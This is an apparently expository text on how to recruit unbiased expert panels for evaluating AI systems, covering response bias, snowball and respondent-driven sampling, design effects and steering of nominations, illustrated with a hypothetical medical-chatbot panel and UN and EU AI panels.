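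Editorial boards and conference committees provide shorter lists of more senior people. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) needed a panel to judge how to measure privacy in artificial data sets that imitate real records. They first listed everyone who had served on the editorial board of a specialist privacy journal, or consistently on the committee of a specialist conference, between 2019 and 2024, which gave them 11 names. Those 11 people and the study's coordinators then nominated nine more, and the researchers checked that each had published relevant work in the past five years. Of the 20 people invited, 13 accepted.

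The example shows how easily a rule-based list can become a mixed one. The rule found only 11 people, so at least two of the 13 panellists came from nominations, and as many as nine could have. The publication check confirmed that the nominees knew the subject, but not whether they thought differently from the people who named them. The rule wasn't entirely free of personal networks either, because editors often invite colleagues onto their boards. Pilgram and colleagues could have extended it to a second journal, or to researchers whose papers they were reviewing, before asking anyone for names. They did get a panel with the technical knowledge they wanted, and deliberately left out patients' representatives and members of ethics committees because the questions were technical.

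Open calls reach people whom no one thought to list. The Red Teaming Network call invited specialists in about 30 fields, from chemistry to child safety, and prioritized geographic diversity. The work was paid and could take as little as five hours a year, which made it easier for people with full-time jobs to take part. But participants had to work under non-disclosure agreements, which may deter academics who want to publish and critics who want to speak freely.

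Marketplaces for paid specialists are fast and can often filter members by qualification. They suit work that needs many hours from many people, such as grading thousands of answers. But AI developers also buy training data from them, so a doctor hired this way may already depend on the industry for part of her income. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used Prolific, a paid survey platform, to recruit 825 members of the American public. To recruit AI researchers, it instead compiled a list of email addresses for people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022.

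### Refusals

Inviting experts at random does not produce a random panel if most of them decline. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) describes a survey sent by individual email to authors from two of that year's conferences. It was completed by 4.25 per cent of 3,010 authors from a conference on human–computer interaction and 2.84 per cent of 3,445 from an AI conference. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part.

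O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts all 7,595 people who started their survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis included 4,260, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. AI Impacts, which runs a rival series of surveys, puts the rate at 4 per cent in its *FAQ* and compares it with 15 per cent for its own 2023 survey. The newest results in that series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from a 2024 survey with just over half as many respondents as the 2023 survey.

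A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Let $p$ be the share of the population that holds some view, and let $k$ be how many times more likely these people are to reply than everyone else. Their share among those who reply is then

$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

In the running example, 40 per cent of clinicians accept the chatbot's advice. Suppose that 10 per cent of these clinicians answer a random invitation, perhaps because they like the technology, and 5 per cent of the objectors do. Then $k = 2$ and $s$ is 57 per cent. A panel of 30 drawn from the replies would approve the advice by about 17 to 13, nearly as one-sided as the 19 to 11 from the invented chain of nominations. Doubling both response rates or sending twice as many invitations wouldn't change the expected split, because $k$ would still be 2.

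It is usually better to invite fewer people and try harder to recruit each of them. An organiser who wants 30 clinicians could draw 150 names, telephone those who ignore the first letter and pay participants enough to replace a day's earnings. Unpaid work favours people who have a cause to promote or whose employers give them the time.

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, paid those who took part and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about human extinction would not be the first to reply. The organisers then looked up details of many people who had not replied, and found that women had taken part at about 66 per cent of the overall rate and people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia at 84 per cent. Both groups' answers differed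 somewhat from those of other participants.

AI Impacts also checked whether people already worried about AI had produced its best-known result, a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. AI Impacts was defending its own survey, but the check is a good one. Worried respondents are therefore unlikely to explain the figure, although the check can't show how researchers who declined the survey for other reasons would have answered.

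A panel organiser can invite clinicians in two stages. The first letter would mention a digital health tool. The second would name the company and the task and ask for consent, since clinicians have to know what they are agreeing to judge. If many people withdraw after the second letter, the organiser learns that the company's name is driving some experts away and can ask them why.

A sampling frame also lets the organiser correct for some refusals. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used information on everyone invited to its survey, including their field, publications, citations, career length and previous use of AI, to estimate how likely each kind of scientist was to reply, and reweighted the answers accordingly. The main results hardly changed. This is reassuring only about bias from the recorded characteristics, because two scientists with identical records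 may still feel differently about AI.

Researchers can't make this check with an open call. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* recruited programmers through a university mailing list, blogging sites and online communities, so no one could count how many people had seen the invitation and ignored it.

Self-selection can be very strong when the subject draws people in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median attendee put the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at around 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The two groups also differed in ways other than willingness to attend, and the Harvard survey worded the question slightly differently and took place more than two years later. Still, an organiser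 who recruited AI experts at such events would get a panel that was very worried about AI risk.

The wording of a call can also affect who applies. "Help us make medical AI safe for everyone" would probably attract people who like the product, and "Help us expose dangerous medical AI" would probably attract its critics. A plain description of the task, the hours and the fee is less likely to attract either. The organiser can also send the call through several professional bodies and ask applicants where they saw it.

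### The UN and EU panels

In the largest recent experiments with open calls, the United Nations and the European Union each chose a scientific panel on AI. The panels are meant mainly to advise on policy and regulation rather than to test products.

The UN's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for 40 places, or about 65 per place. The *Open Call for Candidates* allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excluded UN employees. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

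The panel looks balanced on the characteristics the UN counted, with 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regions. But an open call only determines who is in the pool. Officials still had to choose one applicant in 65, and they gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states, so recommendations could have influenced the selection.

Critics have focused on independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's first report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of individual members' interests. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but the public can't read those disclosures and so can't judge them. Tucker and colleagues also ask how independent the panel is of the states that appointed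 it.

Their complaint most relevant to recruitment is that the panel's report gives much more space to the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing AI. Tucker and colleagues note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Without an account of how the panel selected its topics, readers can't tell whether the members weighed the evidence and decided that these risks matter most, or whether the choice of members settled the question in advance. Tucker and colleagues don't take this as evidence that outside interests have captured the panel. One of them served on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

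The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of scientific impact, and could not work for or have a contract with any AI provider. Each EU country and each associated country covered by the call was to have one to three members if it had suitable candidates. Qualified applicants who were not selected would go on a reserve list. Any panel can keep such a list, which lets the organiser replace someone who leaves without asking the remaining members for names.

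The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Unlike the UN panel's report, the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* provides the members' biographies and declarations of interests.

The ban on current contracts fell between two positions. In a 2024 letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had urged the Commission to avoid any conflict of interest, since AI companies fund so much academic research. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argued that the best researchers often have some contact with industry, and that this is acceptable if enough panel members have none.

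Neither the national limits nor the contract rule addresses shared professional circles. Ten of the 60 members belong to ELLIS, a European research network, according to its own announcement (ELLIS, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN one. A network of leading researchers would have several members on almost any good panel, so these facts don't show that the Commission favoured one circle. To tell whether ten is too many, one would need to know what share of the eligible experts belonged to ELLIS, which is the same kind of baseline that Coleman's index requires.

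### How many clinicians are close to the developer?

The chatbot panel needs that baseline too. In the running example, a clinician counts as close to the developer if at least one of these is true:

- She has worked for the company or received money from it in the past five years.
- She has worked in the past five years at a hospital that tried out the chatbot.
- She has trained or published with one of the company's clinical staff, or knows one of them personally.

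All other eligible clinicians are distant. Suppose 30 per cent of eligible clinicians are close, which is possible in a small country with large hospitals. A panel of 30 that matched the population would have nine close members and 21 distant ones.

A real organiser would have to estimate the 30 per cent. She could draw 1,000 names at random from the registers and send each person a short questionnaire about ties to the company, its staff and the hospitals. Suppose that 200 eligible clinicians reply and 60 of them are close. If the 200 were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be

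$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

so the true share would probably lie between 24 and 36 per cent. That corresponds to between seven and 11 places on the panel.

Most of the people she wrote to did not reply, however, and clinicians who know the company may be more willing to answer a letter about it. Solving the earlier formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}$$

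where $s$ is now the share of close clinicians among those who replied. If close clinicians were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be only 18 per cent. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they were afraid of exposing a conflict of interest, it would be 46 per cent. The panel should then have five close members in the first case and 14 in the second. Refusals can therefore create much more uncertainty than the sampling error does.

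Public records can narrow the range because the organiser can check them even for people who never replied. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1,000 clinicians are eligible, and that hospital staff lists and publication databases show ties to the company for 220 of them, including 50 of the 200 who answered the questionnaire. Those who replied were then somewhat closer to the company than the rest. The questionnaire found 60 close clinicians among the 200, compared with 50 in the records, so the organiser could multiply 220 by 1.2 to estimate that 264 of the 1,000, or about 26 per cent, are close to the company. This assumes that friendships and other unrecorded ties are as common, relative to recorded ones, among people who did not reply as among those who did.

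The share also depends on the definition. It would fall if personal acquaintance did not count, and might double if the definition included anyone who had trained at the same medical school as the company's staff. The organiser should settle the definition before she sees the replies, and also calculate the share under a stricter and a looser version to see how much it changes.

Even a perfect estimate would not guarantee a balanced panel. If exactly 30 per cent of clinicians were close and everyone invited accepted, about 95 in 100 random panels of 30 would have five to 14 close members. An organiser who wants exactly nine close members has to set that number in advance and draw close and distant members separately.

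## How nomination chains favour the people who start them

An organiser can draw close and distant members separately only if she has a list of them. Registers exist for clinicians, but not for people who have tried to make a medical chatbot give dangerous advice, virologists who have used a particular laboratory technique, or engineers whose employers keep their work secret. People with such rare skills often know one another, so an organiser who finds two or three can ask them for more names, and sometimes she has no better way to fill a panel.

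Public health researchers have the same problem finding people who inject drugs or sell sex. No list of these groups exists, and finding them through a general survey would take far too many interviews. Most of the evidence on how nomination chains affect a sample comes from this research, not from studies of experts.

### Snowball sampling and respondent-driven sampling

An ordinary snowball sample starts with people who are easy to reach and includes everyone they name, as Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018) explain in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*. *When the snowball fails to roll* (2017) describes the usual stopping point as saturation, when further interviews add nothing significant. That rule is risky for an expert panel because a circle of people with the same training will soon stop producing new ideas, and the organiser may conclude that she has heard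 every view in the profession.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced a more disciplined version, respondent-driven sampling (RDS), in 1997. It usually works like this:

1. Researchers choose two to ten seeds, the people with whom the chains start. They look for seeds who differ from one another as much as possible and whose example others will follow.
2. Each seed answers the survey and reports how many eligible people he or she knows. That number is the seed's degree.
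3. Each seed gets about three numbered coupons to pass on to eligible acquaintances.
4. The people who bring in these coupons form the first wave. Researchers check that they are eligible and have not taken part before, note who recruited them, interview them and give them coupons of their own.
5. Further waves follow until the sample is large enough. Participants receive one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit.

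The limit on coupons makes the chains longer. If two seeds name 14 people each, they fill a panel of 30 in one wave, and every member is a seed or a seed's acquaintance. If everyone names only two people, the panel needs three waves to reach 30, and more than half its members are three referrals away from a seed. Researchers can use the records of how many contacts each person has and who recruited them to estimate how likely that person was to enter the sample, and weight the answers accordingly.

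An organiser can copy most of respondent-driven sampling to recruit experts, using emails instead of coupons, but should probably not pay participants for each recruit. *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Goel and Salganik, 2009) cites a study of drug injectors in Chicago in which some participants favoured their close contacts, and the payments made this worse.

### Nomination methods made for experts

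*The use of co-nomination to identify expert participants for Technology Foresight* (Nedeva, Georghiou and colleagues, 1996) discusses a related method for finding experts. Technology foresight is an exercise in which many experts try to anticipate which technologies will become important. In co-nomination, the organiser asks experts to name others in their field and links two people if the same respondent names both. The links form a map of the field, which the organiser can use to choose members from several clusters instead of inviting the people with the most nominations. However, a cluster that none of the respondents knows will not appear on the map.

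In *Towards representative expert surveys*, Christopoulos (2009) proposes peer esteem snowballing, which adapts network methods for hidden populations to surveys of experts. Christopoulos concedes that the method has no robust measure of reliability, but argues that in a small field an organiser can be confident of reaching a sizeable part of the expert population.

Sampling theory gives that argument some support. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Gile and Handcock (2009) point out that if recruitment continues until it reaches everyone in a connected network, the choice of seeds no longer affects the result. In a field of 60 people, an organiser could keep asking for names until she hears no new ones. She would then have something close to the missing list and could draw the panel from it at random.

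The risk is greater if the recruiter stops early and invites the people with the most nominations. Ten colleagues at one hospital may all name the same professor. His ten nominations show how prominent he is among the people she asked, which may have little to do with how the rest of the profession sees him.

### Nominations in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment was a UN-backed review of the world's ecosystems by about 1,360 experts between 2001 and 2005. Leifeld and Fisher (2017), in *Membership Nominations in International Scientific Assessments*, reconstructed who had nominated whom among its 361 lead authors and coordinating lead authors. The nominations formed a tree that started with a few founders. Chains of nominations led from Robert Watson, the assessment's co-chair, to 164 others, and from its director, Walter Reid, to 100. The next highest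 total was 25. Watson had nominated Reid, so their totals overlap.

Leifeld and Fisher also estimated what made one expert likely to nominate another. A shared employer or university multiplied the odds of a nomination by about 24, a shared nationality by about five, and shared membership of another international organisation by three or four. A shared area of expertise less than doubled them. This last figure slightly understates the role of expertise, because the model counted work on the same chapter separately, and people who write a chapter together usually share expertise.

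The study shows that a handful of people can shape the membership of a very large panel without choosing most of its members. These figures don't prove favouritism. Leifeld and Fisher accept that nominations through acquaintances may have been an efficient way to find competent, willing people, and they did not test whether other members would have written a different report.

### A model of close and distant clinicians

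Suppose that the chatbot's developer had no register, and that its head of clinical safety started a chain with two clinicians she knows, who are therefore both close to the developer. Close clinicians make up 30 per cent of those eligible. Suppose also that a close clinician names another close one with probability 0.86, and a distant clinician names a close one with probability 0.06.

This is a two-state Markov chain, a model in which a person's group depends only on the group of whoever named that person. If $c_k$ is the expected share of close clinicians in wave $k$, the share in the next wave is

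$$c_{k+1} = 0.86\,c_k + 0.06\,(1 - c_k) = 0.06 + 0.8\,c_k$$

The share stops changing when it reaches 0.30, because $0.06 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.30$. In the long run, the chain therefore reaches close clinicians in the right proportion. Until then, each wave removes a fifth of the remaining excess. Starting with only close seeds,

$$c_k = 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.8^k$$

The 0.8 is the difference between 0.86 and 0.06. It is the chain's second eigenvalue (the first is always 1) and gives the fraction of the seeds' influence that remains after each referral. It would be 0 if the seeds had no effect beyond themselves, and 1 if the chain never left the group in which it started. In this example, it also equals Coleman's index for both groups.

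If everyone names two people who accept, the panel fills up as follows.

| Wave | People | Expected share close | Expected number close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 16 | 66% | 10.5 |
| Whole panel | 30 | 73% | 22.0 |

This panel has about 22 close members, but would have nine if it matched the profession. The head of clinical safety chose only two of these close members, and no one in the model tries to favour the company.

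This could change the panel's verdict. Suppose that three-quarters of close clinicians and a quarter of distant ones accept the chatbot's advice to wait at home, which keeps overall acceptance at 40 per cent. The panel would then approve the advice by about 18 to 12, even though most of the profession would reject it.

### Better seeds or longer chains

The next table keeps the panel at 30 and the same illustrative probabilities, but changes the seeds and the number of referrals.

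| Seeds | Referrals per person | Waves after the seeds | Expected number close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two close | 14 | 1 | 26 |
| Two close | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Two close | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| One close, one distant | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Two distant | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Longer chains help, but slowly. If each person refers one other, the two chains need 14 waves, which would take more than six months at two weeks per wave. A chain would also end if one person declined or forgot to reply. Public health researchers give each participant three coupons partly to prevent this.

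The organiser could instead keep two referrals from each member and let the panel grow. After six waves it would have 254 members, and 54 per cent would still be close to the seeds. Most people in a branching chain belong to its last few waves, so the panel has to become very large before its typical member is far from the seeds.

Replacing one close seed with a distant one does more to correct the share of close clinicians on a panel of 30 than cutting each person's referrals from two to one, and it takes almost no extra effort. An organiser could go further and start with three close and seven distant seeds, who each name two people. Every wave would then have the right share of close clinicians on average. Distant seeds are hard to find because everyone the head of clinical safety knows is close by definition. She would have to find them through an open call, a publication list or an organisation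 with no ties to the company.

Even with balanced seeds, one group may recruit more people than the other. In a study of New York jazz musicians that Goel and Salganik cite, women recruited 1.4 people on average and men 0.85. Clinicians who like the company may similarly be better at persuading colleagues to join. Suppose each close clinician recruits two people and each distant clinician recruits one. A wave with 74 close and 26 distant clinicians would recruit 174 people, of whom about 129, or 74 per cent, would again be close. The chain would therefore settle at 74 per cent close instead of 30 per cent, and adding more waves would not correct it.

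The model is probably also too optimistic in assuming that all distant clinicians name people in the same way, whoever recruited them. Gile, Beaudry and colleagues report that data from real RDS studies contradict this kind of assumption. For example, HIV-positive drug users were more likely to recruit HIV-negative people if an HIV-negative person had recruited them. Similarly, a distant clinician named by a close colleague may have more friends near the company than other distant clinicians. The seeds' influence would then last longer than the formula predicts.

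### When a larger sample adds little information

Even if an organiser could pick the two seeds at random from all eligible clinicians, which would remove the bias on average, the panels could still be very uneven. Under the same model, a panel would have nine close members on average, with a standard deviation of about seven, compared with 2.5 for 30 clinicians drawn independently at random. Many panels would be nearly all distant, and some would be mostly close.

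Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size. Here the design effect is about 7.8, so the 30 recruits estimate the share of close clinicians about as precisely as four people drawn at random would. The loss would be smaller for a question on which close and distant clinicians disagree less sharply, and would disappear if they answered alike.

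Normally, an organiser can improve precision by recruiting more people. Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, showed that this works much less well in a branching chain if the groups are sufficiently separate. Let $m$ be the average number of referrals per person and $\lambda$ the second eigenvalue. The threshold is

$$m\lambda^2 = 1$$

Adding a wave to the chain shows why. The sample becomes about $m$ times larger, which would reduce the variance to about $1/m$ if the sample were random. But people's answers in the chain are correlated, and each referral separating two people multiplies the correlation by $\lambda$. The extra wave adds about two referrals to the path between most pairs of people in the latest waves, one on each side of their common recruiter, so it multiplies their correlation by about $\lambda^2$. If $\lambda^2$ is larger than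 $1/m$, the correlation falls more slowly than the sample grows, and it determines how quickly the variance falls.

For the illustrative clinicians, $m\lambda^2 = 2 \times 0.64 = 1.28$, which is above the threshold. Doubling a large sample would reduce the variance by about 36 per cent, not by half. In general, above the threshold the variance falls roughly as

$$n^{2\log_m \lambda}$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample. Here the exponent is about −0.64, compared with −1 for a random sample. To halve the margin of error, the organiser would need between eight and nine times as many people instead of four times as many.

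The number of referrals matters as much as the divisions in the profession. With $\lambda = 0.8$, an average of 1.5 referrals per person would keep the chain just below the threshold. In the earlier invented example, where five clinicians each named five colleagues, the eigenvalue for their opinions was only 0.5. But five referrals per person gives $5 \times 0.25 = 1.25$, so that chain would also have crossed the threshold if it had continued.

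Rohe's proof allows the same person to enter the sample twice, which an organiser would not permit. He therefore also simulated sampling without repeats, drawing up to 500 people from networks of 10,000 with an average of two referrals per person. As the sample grew, the design effect stayed roughly constant when the eigenvalue was 0.6 but rose quickly when it was 0.8. The usual central limit theorem also fails above the threshold, according to *Central limit theorems for network driven sampling* (2015). That theorem is the standard justification for margins of error, so an organiser can't rely on one calculated in the ordinary way.

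The threshold describes what happens as samples become large. A panel of 30 can be unreliable even below the threshold, because its design effect can still be large.

### Simulations of biased seeds and divided networks

Gile and Handcock tested RDS on simulated networks of 1,000 people, a fifth of whom were infected. Each sample had 500 people, and each participant recruited up to two others. The researchers compared two levels of homophily. At the lower level, a tie between two infected people was five times as likely as a tie between an infected and an uninfected person, and at the higher level it was 13 times as likely. When the seeds were balanced, estimates at the higher level had 3.5 times the variance of those at the lower level.

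The two-state calculation used for the clinicians gives second eigenvalues of about 0.44 and 0.71 for these networks. If each person makes two referrals, the more divided network is almost exactly at Rohe's threshold. The illustrative clinician network is more divided than either, with a second eigenvalue of 0.8.

Gile and Handcock also started some chains only with infected people and others only with uninfected people. The seeds still biased the results after hundreds of recruits, and the bias was greater when the network was more divided. Six seeds followed by six waves produced less bias than 20 seeds followed by four waves, although both designs ended with 500 people. Adding seeds therefore doesn't fix the bias if they all come from the same group, because they take places that later waves could have filled.

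In these simulations, leaving the seeds and the first wave out of the final analysis removed nearly all the bias, but leaving out another wave brought it back in the opposite direction. The chain had already recruited many of the infected people, who could not enter again, so the remaining waves had too few of them. An organiser who discards the company's immediate circle could similarly end up with too few experts close to it, and would also lose people whose skills she needs.

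Branching adds to the problem even when the seeds are fair. In a 2009 paper, Goel and Salganik consider two groups of equal size, in which 30 and 10 per cent of people have a disease, with a second eigenvalue of 0.8. A single chain of 500 people gave as precise an estimate of the disease's prevalence as a random sample of 335. When each person could recruit up to three others, at rates taken from a study in Mexico, a sample of 500 was only as precise as a random sample of 136. The average number of referrals in the Mexican study was 1.5, so $m\lambda^2$ was 0.96, just below Rohe's threshold.

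Invented networks may not resemble real ones, so Goel and Salganik (*Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, 2010) repeated the exercise on 85 networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them drug injectors or sex workers, and the others were networks of friendships in 84 American schools. The simulations drew 10,000 samples of 500 people from each network.

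The estimates were almost unbiased on average because the simulated seeds were fair. But the median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 was typically about as precise as a simple random sample of 45 or 85 people, respectively. The standard 95 per cent confidence intervals were also far too narrow. For the median trait in Colorado Springs, they contained the true value only 52 per cent of the time. Rohe attributes this partly to the method treating the sample as a single chain, which can never cross the threshold, when the real chains branched.

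These simulations assumed that everyone agreed to take part, chose contacts at random and knew exactly how many contacts they had, so real studies would probably do worse. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects*, which used data from nine studies in six countries, also concluded that the common practice of doubling the sample size may not be enough.

In some networks, only a few people connect one group to another. A nomination chain can exhaust one part of such a network and stop there (Rocha, Thorson and colleagues, 2015, *Respondent-driven sampling bias induced by clustering and community structure in social networks*). In an expert field, the connecting person might be the one researcher who attends both the safety and the ethics conferences. If she is too busy to answer an email, the organiser may never learn about the people she would have named. Khabbazian,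 Hanlon and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling*, call these sparse connections "referral bottlenecks" and propose changing the referral request to get chains through them.

None of these simulations used a network of experts. Professional networks could be more open than school friendships, since people change jobs and meet at conferences, or more closed, since a few senior people often control appointments. The exact design effects therefore shouldn't be applied to an AI panel. Results should still depend on the seeds, the separation between groups and the branching, because that dependence follows from how the chains grow.

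### RDS assumptions that expert nominations break

The statistical corrections used with RDS depend on assumptions that are doubtful even for drug users and usually more doubtful for experts, so an organiser who copies the RDS procedure may not be able to rely on them.

The corrections assume that ties are mutual. They use the number of people someone knows to estimate how many could have recruited that person, so if a clinician can name a colleague, the colleague must also be able to name her. But esteem is often one-sided. Hundreds of doctors may be able to name a famous cardiologist who has never heard of most of them. The organiser could accept only mutual acquaintances, but that might make estimates from the chain less precise. When Goel and Salganik counted school friendships only if the students named each other, the median design effect rose from 5.9 to 18.9.

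People must also be able to say how many eligible contacts they have. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021), in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*, examined 53 RDS samples with 36,547 participants and found that people with more than 15 contacts gave imprecise answers. A senior clinician may know several hundred eligible colleagues and is unlikely to count them accurately.

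RDS also assumes that participants choose at random among their contacts, but expert nominators choose deliberately when an organiser asks them for the best person they know. When Gile and Handcock made participants only 20 per cent more likely to choose an infected contact than an uninfected one, the estimates became too high whichever seeds they used. The preferences in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment were far stronger. However, a shared employer or nationality would bias a verdict only if it was related to the experts' opinions.

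The population should also be much larger than the sample. If only 60 people have a rare skill, a panel of 30 includes half of them. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, samples this large gave biased estimates if infected people had even 10 per cent more contacts than others. The correction gave well-connected people less weight because they should have been easier to recruit, but a sample that includes most of the population also includes many of the less connected people.

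A small population helps, however, because a chain that has recruited most of the experts close to the people who started it has to move on to distant ones. In simulations, Gile and Handcock found that a biased choice of starting participants did much more harm when people could enter the sample repeatedly, because the chain could then stay in the same group indefinitely.

Finally, the corrections need many waves of nominations, which expert panels rarely have. Pilgram and colleagues' privacy panel had one round of nominations after its initial list of 11 people. With one close seed and the illustrative probabilities, the share of close clinicians takes nine waves to come within ten percentage points of the true 30 per cent. An organiser with 30 places and two referrals per person will have filled the panel long before then.

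The recruiter should record who named whom, when, and who declined, even if the records can't support a full statistical correction. In the panel that began with two clinicians, half the members trace back to each of them. Without the records, a reader would see only 30 names from different hospitals.

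## Steering nominations with quotas and targeted requests

An organiser who must rely on nominations can still influence whom people name. Quota steering directs recruitment or nominations so that set numbers of people come from specified groups. Other methods change the nomination chains without setting numbers, and one works even if the organiser doesn't know what the groups are.

| Method | What the organiser needs to know | Main weakness |
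|---|---|---|
| Seeds from opposed camps | Which camps exist | Misses camps she hasn't heard of |
| Limit on names per person | Who named whom | Similar people can still name one another |
| Reward for recruiting a scarce group | Who belongs to the group | People may misreport who belongs |
| Request for a randomly drawn group | The groups and their sizes | Nominators may know no one in the group |
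| Random draw from each person's contacts | Each person's contacts | The contacts may all be similar |
| Network sampling with memory | Everyone's contacts, combined in one list | Takes many interviews |
| Anti-cluster request | Nothing about the groups | Nominators may find it hard to follow |

### Seeds, limits and rewards

The simplest change is to start with people who disagree. For the chatbot panel, the organiser could take a disputed question, such as whether to accept the chatbot's wait-at-home advice, and look for people on each side who have argued their position in journals or at professional meetings.

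A WHO manual on respondent-driven sampling (2013) describes what can happen when the seeds, the first participants recruited, are too similar. In a Chilean survey of men who have sex with men, all the seeds came from two well-established organisations and belonged to one large circle of men who identified as gay or homosexual. Men who identified as bisexual were only starting to appear when recruitment ended.

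Each camp needs at least two seeds, because some seeds recruit no one, as happened in 35 of the 86 surveys for which the WHO had data. Including people who know both sides also helps. A survey of sex workers in Bangkok used three interview sites, and its organisers made sure each site had a seed who could recruit someone from another site. A clinician who has worked for both a technology company and a patients' charity could do the same for the chatbot panel. However, people who have argued a position in public may hold it more strongly than most of those who share it.

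Limiting how many people each person can nominate stops one well-connected person from filling the panel. The limit should also count indirect nominations, since chains that began with one co-chair of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment led to almost half of its leading authors. If no more than six of the panel's 30 places can trace back to any one seed (the person who starts a chain), including the seed's own place, the organiser needs at least five seeds. This limit doesn't prevent all five seeds from coming from the same hospital.

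Heckathorn, who introduced respondent-driven sampling, later tried paying people extra for recruits from a scarce group, which he called steering incentives. In a survey of people who injected drugs in Meriden, Connecticut, participants earned more for recruiting someone aged 18 to 25. The share of young people was 70 per cent higher among the 190 participants interviewed after the payments began than among the 196 interviewed before. The increase is large, though something else may have changed between the two periods.

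Researchers can also adjust the rewards during a study as they learn which ones work for whom. Weltz, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling*, found that this made recruitment more efficient than fixed rewards, but they tested it only in simulations. An organiser recruiting a panel of 30 would probably fill it before learning much about which rewards work.

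If an expert names a clinician who is distant from the company, the organiser could reward them with an extra nomination instead of money. But any reward gives people a reason to describe a friend of the company as distant, so the organiser would have to check the clinician's ties herself.

### Asking for a group at random

Khabbazian and colleagues imagine a population divided into two communities, East and West, in which 90 per cent of each person's friends belong to their own community. If people nominate friends at random, only 10 per cent of nominations cross between communities. If the organiser instead flips a coin before each request, asking for someone from West on heads and someone from East on tails, half the nominations will cross, provided that everyone knows at least one person in each community.

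Close and distant clinicians are not equally common, so the chatbot's organiser would need a weighted coin. Distant clinicians make up 70 per cent of the illustrative population, and she would therefore ask for a distant clinician with probability 0.7 and a close one with probability 0.3. Suppose that she starts with two close seeds, as before, and that each person names two others. If everyone can do what she asks, the expected number of close members is

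$$2 + 28 \times 0.3 = 10.4$$

or about 35 per cent of the panel. Without steering, the same seeds would produce about 22 close members. The small excess that remains comes entirely from the seeds, because a nominee's group no longer depends on who made the nomination.

The result is worse if close clinicians know few distant ones. Suppose that they can meet only half of the requests for a distant clinician and name another close one when they can't. A close nominator then names a close person with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. If distant nominators can always comply, the expected share of close clinicians in the next wave is

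$$c_{k+1} = 0.65\,c_k + 0.30\,(1 - c_k) = 0.30 + 0.35\,c_k$$

About 17 of the 30 members would be close. Even a very long chain would settle at 46 per cent close instead of 30 per cent, because every failed request adds a close clinician in place of a distant one. The organiser should refuse such substitutes. If a nominator can't think of a distant clinician, the organiser can fill the place from an open call or a publication list.

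The few distant clinicians whom close clinicians know may also be unusual. A consultant who helped design the chatbot may know only one distant nurse, through a shared enthusiasm for medical technology. She would count as distant but might reach the same verdict as him.

### Drawing from people's contacts

Nominators may favour the contacts most like themselves. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026), each participant lists as many eligible contacts as possible, and the researchers, rather than the participant, draw the next recruits from the list at random.

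Researchers tested the random draw by telephone with garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. For comparison, they followed other referral chains in which they called the contacts participants felt most comfortable referring. They checked both samples against a conventional survey from 2017. With the better of two analysis methods, the random draw reduced the typical error by about 20 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the 2017 figure for five of six characteristics, compared with four for the comfortable referrals.

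This evidence is modest because some of the characteristics may have changed since 2017 and the results cover only men. Too few women gave names to keep their referral chains going. The researchers think many women had limited access to phones and few friends among their colleagues, or were afraid of causing trouble for the people they named.

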